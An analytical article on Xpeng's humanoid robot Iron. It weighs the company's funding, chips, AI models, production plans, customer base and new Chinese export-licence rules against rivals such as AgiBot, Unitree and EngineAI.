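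The Xpeng unit that develops Iron has enough money for now. In August 2026 it raised a similar amount from investors to the 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million) that Unitree planned to raise in its Shanghai listing that month. Having a large parent company has since become more useful, because investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, and AgiBot reportedly delayed its own listing. The research firm GGII expects at least 15% of Chinese humanoid makers to fail or find a buyer within three years. Xpeng's cash could help its robot unit outlast some of them.

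Integration can help Xpeng build a robot cheaply and reliably, but it doesn't provide the touch data and skilled hands the robot needs to be useful for more than talking. Until some company solves that problem, a specialist that buys its chips and has more customers will probably learn faster than Xpeng which jobs are worth doing.

### Xpeng's position in four areas

Xpeng has more control over the supply and design of its chips than other Chinese robot makers. Its chips haven't been proven faster, and most of the money it saves on them comes from its cars.

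Xpeng is one of several strong developers of AI **models** for robots. Its small robot model matches a much larger American one on an easy simulated test, but Xpeng and its Chinese rivals have not published results for their robots on the same set of real tasks. Xpeng has also lost some of its robotics talent to EngineAI, which Zhao Tongyang left to start in 2023. He had co-founded an earlier robot company with Xpeng, and much of EngineAI's core team came from there. EngineAI now sells its T800 humanoid from about £20,600, roughly 60% of Iron's expected price.

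Xpeng has a large **production** line but little experience of running it. IDC expected several leading Chinese companies to be able to make tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026, so Xpeng's planned capacity is not unusual. If Xpeng sold 20,000 robots in 2027, the low end of Gu Hongdi's "tens of thousands", it would sell about 40% more than AgiBot did in the first nine months of 2026, and two fifths as many as the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expected all makers to ship that year. To sell that many, Xpeng would need the world market to grow very quickly, or would have to take many customers from companies that already know them.

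Xpeng is far behind in winning paying customers. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while Iron has yet to go on sale. Selling abroad may also become harder just as Xpeng starts. From 29 December 2026, companies will need a licence to export large legged robots, robot joints and robot software from China, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Iron may well need a licence before its worldwide launch, and so may some of Xpeng's later software updates. AgiBot and Unitree face the same rules, but they already have foreign customers and can spread the cost of compliance over many more robots.
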